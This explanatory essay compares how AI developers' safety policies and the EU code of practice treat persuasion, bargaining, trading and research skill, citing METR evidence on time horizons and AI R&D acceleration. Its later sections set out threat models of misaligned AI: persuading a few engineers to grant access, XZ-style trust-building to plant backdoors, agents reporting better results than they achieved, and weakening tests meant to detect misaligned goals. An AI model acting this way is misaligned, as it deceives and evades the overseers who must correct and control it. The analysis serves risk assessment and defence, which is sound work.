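Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on anything it had observed in current models.

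The October 2024 version of the policy set the threshold at a year in which AI advanced as much as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic measured this in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, and estimated that it had been growing about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth in one would therefore be 35², or roughly a thousandfold. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires about five times the 2024 pace. The baselines differ, but Anthropic's threshold looks considerably easier to reach, so its announcement doesn't imply that OpenAI would consider the same progress critical.

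Taking expected progress into account gives a company time to prepare safeguards before it needs them. It also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, because they can test a current model but not a forecast about the next one.

The 2024 version had no counterpart for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said it didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. This reason differs from OpenAI's, and it has weakened over time. Most of the large persuasion experiments came later, and Anthropic's models did best in several of them. These experiments made it much clearer how to measure persuasion, but not how much persuasion would be catastrophic.

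### The EU's code of practice

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code gives harmful manipulation the same formal status as cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control over AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes the same four risks in its *Safety and Security Framework*. It wrote this example policy for a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on a draft of the code.

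A broader idea of harm helps explain why manipulation is on this list and not on OpenAI's. A later version of the example by METR (2025) defines systemic risks to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society. A manipulated election can meet that definition even if nobody dies. The code also covers propensities, so how often a model uses manipulative tactics can matter even when they don't work.

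The code requires OpenAI to address manipulation, which its own Preparedness Framework leaves out. OpenAI does so in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document sets a much lower threshold for severity. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

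Even with the lower standard, OpenAI has set no threshold for manipulation. It divides cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control into three tiers each, according to what a model can do. For manipulation, it says only that its approach is "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not yet for manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing it beforehand.

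There is a good case for monitoring, because a test before release can't show how many people a campaign will reach, and reach may matter more than how persuasive each message is. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and knowing how persuasive a new model is would help it decide how closely to watch that model. The case for monitoring is therefore a weak argument against testing.

Research skill is less prominent in the code than manipulation because it isn't one of the four named risks. OpenAI treats self-improvement as one of several routes to loss of control, but its rules for self-improvement are more specific. It describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

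### Who tracks what?

The table compares the policies and the code. The Anthropic row combines the 2024 policy with the company's 2026 announcement.

| | Persuasion | Negotiation | Trading | Research skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Tracked, with four ratings | No threshold | No threshold | Part of model autonomy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Handled outside the framework | No threshold | No threshold | High and Critical thresholds |
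| OpenAI, May 2026 | Named risk, but no tiers | No threshold | No threshold | Part of loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Threshold for harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Thresholds |
| Anthropic | No threshold in 2024 | No threshold in 2024 | No threshold in 2024 | Threshold, met in 2026 on expected progress |
| EU code | One of four named risks | Not a named risk | Not a named risk | Treated by OpenAI as a route to loss of control |

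None of these documents sets a threshold for negotiation or trading. The closest is OpenAI's research category for autonomous replication, which covers models that could survive without human help and acquire the resources to keep running. Being able to bargain or trade profitably would make this easier. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control similarly includes models that can gather resources while people are trying to stop them.

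Negotiation would probably fail the severity criterion, one of OpenAI's five, because a model that haggles well rarely does more than cost the other side some money. Trading is more likely to meet it, because a market crash can destroy hundreds of billions of dollars. But nobody has shown that a more skilled trading model would be more likely to cause a crash, and thousands of mediocre agents making the same trade might be worse. A trading threshold would also be very hard to apply, because it can take years of results to tell a skilled trader from a lucky one, and developers release new models every few months.

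## Are persuasion and strategy as dangerous as research skill?

Developers' safety policies give research skill more weight than persuasion, and leave out bargaining and trading. Whether those priorities make sense depends on how good models already are at research and how much harm each ability could do.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure is the time horizon, though it covers mostly software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

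p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5. With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented b of 1, the model would succeed at 75% of nine-hour tasks, and at 80% of tasks that take just under seven hours.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 27 hours. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

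*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November 2026. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could become 12 or 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase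 from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the best models are now far beyond that range.

A bigger problem is that the tasks have checkable answers, while much research doesn't. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

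*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Naam estimates that the horizons METR's data would predict at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, which is about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from another index and because some of the staff's requests may have been impossible. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of how a model would handle a day of ordinary research.

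### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Even a model that can't do research alone could be dangerous in this way if it made human researchers much faster. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

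The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the growth rate since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

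If progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the methods. Suppose better methods supplied a share s of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, methods must improve a times as fast, where

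(1 − s) + s × a = 2, so a = 1 + 1/s.

If s is one half, a is 3, and if s is two-thirds, a is 2.5. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up only the work by a factor of L makes methods improve √L times as fast, so L has to be a². Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration, Cotra takes a to be 2 to 3, which puts L between 4 and 9. Cotra then raises L to about 10 because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12.

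The answer depends heavily on the starting point. METR said it would not be surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3. With that figure and s at one half, the same steps give a speed-up of about 2.6 before the final adjustment. Staff estimates don't strongly confirm the answer, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that is closer to the randomised trials in persuasion research. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and it compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helped over working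 without AI.

Models have been much less successful at coming up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agent ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

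These results are consistent with each other if AI mostly speeds up the parts of research that people can specify and check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Why research skill might matter more

The main argument that research skill is more dangerous is that it can improve itself. An AI model that is good at research could help build a better researcher, which could help build a still better one. The same process could also improve persuasion, bargaining and hacking. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research produces many years of progress in months.

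Whether this happens depends on two opposing effects. Better models speed up research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Five generations would then take 40 months instead of 60, and on paper an unlimited number would fit into

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

If difficulty grows faster than ability and each generation takes 20% longer than the last, the first five take 89 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

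A doubled rate of progress is some evidence that the first effect is stronger, but it covers only one year at one company. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that a runaway process could be less than a year away, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is important because a shortage of computing power for experiments or of good research ideas could stop the process early.

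Persuasion has a much weaker loop of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues used records of earlier conversations to make chatbots more persuasive, but the gains were modest, especially for commercial models. There is also a limit to how much people will change their minds. A model that already gets 60% of voters to agree can't double that share, whereas a researcher can keep finding cheaper ways to train models as long as any remain.

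Research also spreads more easily. If someone discovers how to train a model at half the cost, the method works in every data centre that has the instructions. A persuasive prompt is just as easy to copy, but the software still has to persuade each voter separately. Most voters aren't willing to listen, and those who do listen also hear from rival campaigns, which can buy similar software. Competition is even more direct in trading, because everyone who acts on the same good idea makes it less profitable.

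The contrast can be overstated. Research inside an AI company needs no audience, but it needs a budget, computing power and managers who let it continue. Research in other fields can face longer delays. A new drug, for example, needs years of trials. Software research probably faces the fewest of these obstacles, which is why the feedback argument is usually about AI research rather than science in general.

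### Four arguments for worrying about the other abilities

Writers on AI risk have long included persuasion and strategy among the most dangerous abilities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that could let an AI system overpower human civilisation. Two are forms of research skill (intelligence amplification and technology research), and three are close to the abilities tested in persuasion, business and trading experiments (strategizing, social manipulation and economic productivity). The sixth is hacking.

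Bostrom singled out intelligence amplification because a system that can improve its own intelligence can then gain the other five abilities. But he added that a system could also start from a different ability. One that excelled only at strategy, for example, might get human researchers to concentrate on improving it. On this view, limiting research skill would block the most direct route to power but not the others.

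Judging by the vending and trading tests, current models are far from having a superpower in strategy, and Owen and Bye's experiment shows that they don't have one in research either. The trend is better documented for research, where time horizons grow about tenfold a year. Vending scores have also risen quickly, but most strategic abilities have no similar record, so it is unclear whether they are improving more slowly or just being tested less.

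In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a lower bar than Bostrom. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A system doesn't need to excel at all of these, but it must also make plans and understand how its actions would affect its power over people.

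Models already out-argue elite debaters in text, so by that standard persuasion may look more urgent than research. But Carlsmith's definition also requires the skill to give its user significant power, and arguing with paid strangers doesn't give anyone that. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for long. Persuasive skill would bring much more power if people routinely asked an AI whom to vote for or what to believe.

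In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, argued that AI could do lasting damage through persuasion without being generally intelligent or having goals of its own. Political groups would use chatbots, tailored news feeds and software that coaches people through conversations to recruit and keep followers. As the tools improved, people would find it harder to reason together about anything, including the dangers of AI. By the time more capable systems arrived, society might be too divided or misled to control them.

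The eight-week experiment with a covertly biased chatbot is some evidence against this, since it barely moved people's views on a universal basic income. But it can't settle the matter, because the researchers randomly assigned individuals, most of whose friends and colleagues weren't in the study. In Kokotajlo's scenario, people also persuade each other, and a group gradually loses touch with anyone who disagrees. Testing this would require assigning whole communities to different chatbots and following them for years. Small effects could add up within a community, or arguments with neighbours could cancel them out.

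Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that powerful persuasion might arrive before AI could do advanced science, partly because developers can easily collect data on how people respond to a chatbot. Companies would also have commercial reasons to build engaging AI companions that people come to trust. Groups could use such systems to protect their members' beliefs from challenge, and those beliefs might then become permanent.

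Barnes was partly right about the order. Models beat elite debaters in text conversations before any agent matched the human training method in Owen and Bye's test. But developers have found it easier to get training data for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in those two fields. Barnes later founded METR and helped produce its November time horizons.

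Evidence that most persuasive effects fade within months also counts against her concern about permanence. But people in these studies talked to a chatbot only once, whereas a companion talks to its user every day. The UBI experiment came closer to this, but no experiment has yet tested a persuader that people have trusted for years.

### Persuading the few people who matter

None of these mass effects may be necessary if a model can win over a handful of well-placed people. An official could approve a dangerous system, an engineer could give it access to the internet, and an auditor could overlook a warning sign. A model that persuaded only one person in fifty would be useless to a national campaign. But if any one of 20 engineers could grant the access it wanted, and each had an independent 2% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one did would be

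1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

Requiring two of the 20 to agree would lower this to about 6%. The real chances wouldn't be independent, since an argument that convinces one engineer may convince a colleague with similar views, and a second approver would therefore be less useful than calculated.

Experiments on public opinion provide almost no evidence about that 2%. They measure an average change among thousands of people with little at stake, while a model trying to escape its developer's control would need a large change in one person who could lose their job. Engineers and auditors also know more about the subject than voters do, work with colleagues who might notice, and may have training in security. On the other hand, a determined persuader could study one person for months, invent an emergency, or offer money, and research ethics would rule out most of these tactics in an experiment.

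Real cases show that such persuasion can work. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published conversations with it and said he had invited a lawyer to speak to it at its request. Google fired him. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models, and nobody had told it to recruit him. But Lemoine couldn't release the model, and his colleagues disagreed with him, which shows why one sympathetic insider may not be enough.

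Patiently earning someone's trust can do more damage than a clever argument. In 2024 a software engineer found a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after more than two years of useful work on the project. Other accounts had complained that the volunteer maintainer was too slow, and he eventually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish new versions. An AI agent that writes good code and can keep up a friendly correspondence for years could try the same thing on hundreds of projects at once. It would need research or engineering skill as well as persuasion, because Jia Tan earned the maintainer's trust by doing useful work.

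Tricking someone into a single mistake is easier to test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% of those who received a personalised email written by AI clicked the link, the same percentage as for emails written by human experts. For generic spam, the figure was 12%. Clicking a link is much less serious than handing over a company's secrets, but it is often an attacker's first step.

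Models also influence insiders through ordinary reports on their work. The agents in Owen and Bye's test claimed better results than they had achieved. Owen and Bye noticed, and METR's staff weren't fooled by the useless test designs either. But as models produce more research than people have time to check, more decisions will depend on summaries written by the models. A misleading summary can mislead a hurried reader without any charm or emotional appeal.

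Outside review also involves few people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who used free credit from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. Nothing suggests that a model misled them, but to do so it would have had to convince only a few people.

A company could test a model's persuasive ability directly by hiring security-trained engineers, giving them something valuable to protect in a simulated office, and letting the model try to talk them out of it over several weeks. If none of n people gave way, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 3/n, so it would take about 300 people to show that the rate was below 1%. Even with a 1% chance of failure each, a group of 20 employees would have an 18% chance of at least one failure.

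### Discoveries need money and allies

Someone who wanted power would need several of these abilities, though the argument so far has treated them as alternatives. A company that discovers a much better battery still has to raise money, find suppliers and persuade regulators. Similarly, a model that designed a better AI system would need someone to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training that system.

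Cotra's calculation illustrates this for AI research. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, making researchers 10 times as fast while computing power stays fixed improves methods only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as fast. Getting the full factor of 10 would also take 10 times as much computing power for experiments. Somebody has to pay for those chips, so persuading investors or bargaining with suppliers could remove a bottleneck that more research skill can't.

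Better research also produces more persuasive models, as with the newer GPT-4o and the reward models in *Levers*, and a discovery gives its owner something to bargain with. Research skill probably contributes more to the other abilities than they contribute to it, because people can supply the money, allies and plans that those abilities would bring. An AI company already has executives, lawyers and lobbyists, but it can't make its research 10 times as fast by hiring, because good researchers are scarce and members of large teams get in each other's way.

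This makes research skill the more worrying addition to an organisation that is already powerful. A small group with no connections, or an AI system acting against its developer, can't rely on willing human partners, so it may need persuasion and strategy to make use of its discoveries. But hacking can also provide access, as it did for the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

### Comparing the risks

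The table compares the abilities on five criteria. It separates persuading the public from persuading insiders because the evidence and possible harm for each are very different.

| | Persuading the public | Persuading insiders | Bargaining and trading | Research skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | A swung election or widespread false beliefs | As bad as whatever the insider controls | Mostly lost money, with a small chance of a market crash | New weapons, or AI that people can't control |
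| **Speed** | Weeks or months, limited by attention | From one click to several years | Seconds for a trade, but gains soon shrink | Months, and possibly faster with feedback |
| **Reversibility** | Most opinions drift back, but an election result stands | A stolen model or secret is gone for good | Courts can often order compensation | Nobody can take back a published discovery |
| **Defences** | Rival campaigns and showing people the chatbot's instructions | Second approvers, access limits and activity logs | Spending limits and checks before signing | Security, control of computing power and human review |
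| **Measurement** | Good for one conversation, poor for whole campaigns | Almost none | Good for simple bargains, poor for trading | Good for checkable tasks, poor for judgement |

Research skill ranks first mainly because of the severity and speed of the harm it could cause. That ranking depends on the feedback argument, which is the least certain part of the case. If improvements soon become too hard to find, research skill would still matter for weapons and cyberattacks, but it would no longer increase every other danger at once. The ranking is not based on current harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

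The ability to persuade insiders probably ranks second in danger, ahead of the ability to persuade the public. Its worst outcome is as bad as that of research skill, because a persuaded insider could release the system that the research produced. Defences such as a second approver are familiar and take few resources, which makes the risk easier to reduce but doesn't show that companies have reduced it. This ranking is based on reasoning and a few cases, so a good experiment could easily change it.

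The ranking also depends on who is doing the harm. In misuse, a person directs the model, as when a government runs a propaganda campaign or a criminal designs a virus. Persuading the public is mostly a misuse risk, because it is usually people who want to win elections. Bargaining and trading are misuse risks too. A developer can reduce misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and by watching for suspicious accounts, though neither works on an open model that people run on their own computers.

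A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, would have more reason to mislead the few people who supervise it than to change the views of millions of voters. Research skill is dangerous here because a misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on its goals or weaken the tests meant to detect them. Refusals don't protect against this, because nobody has asked the model to do it. Access limits and second approvers still help, as does having people check the experiments directly instead of relying on the model's account.
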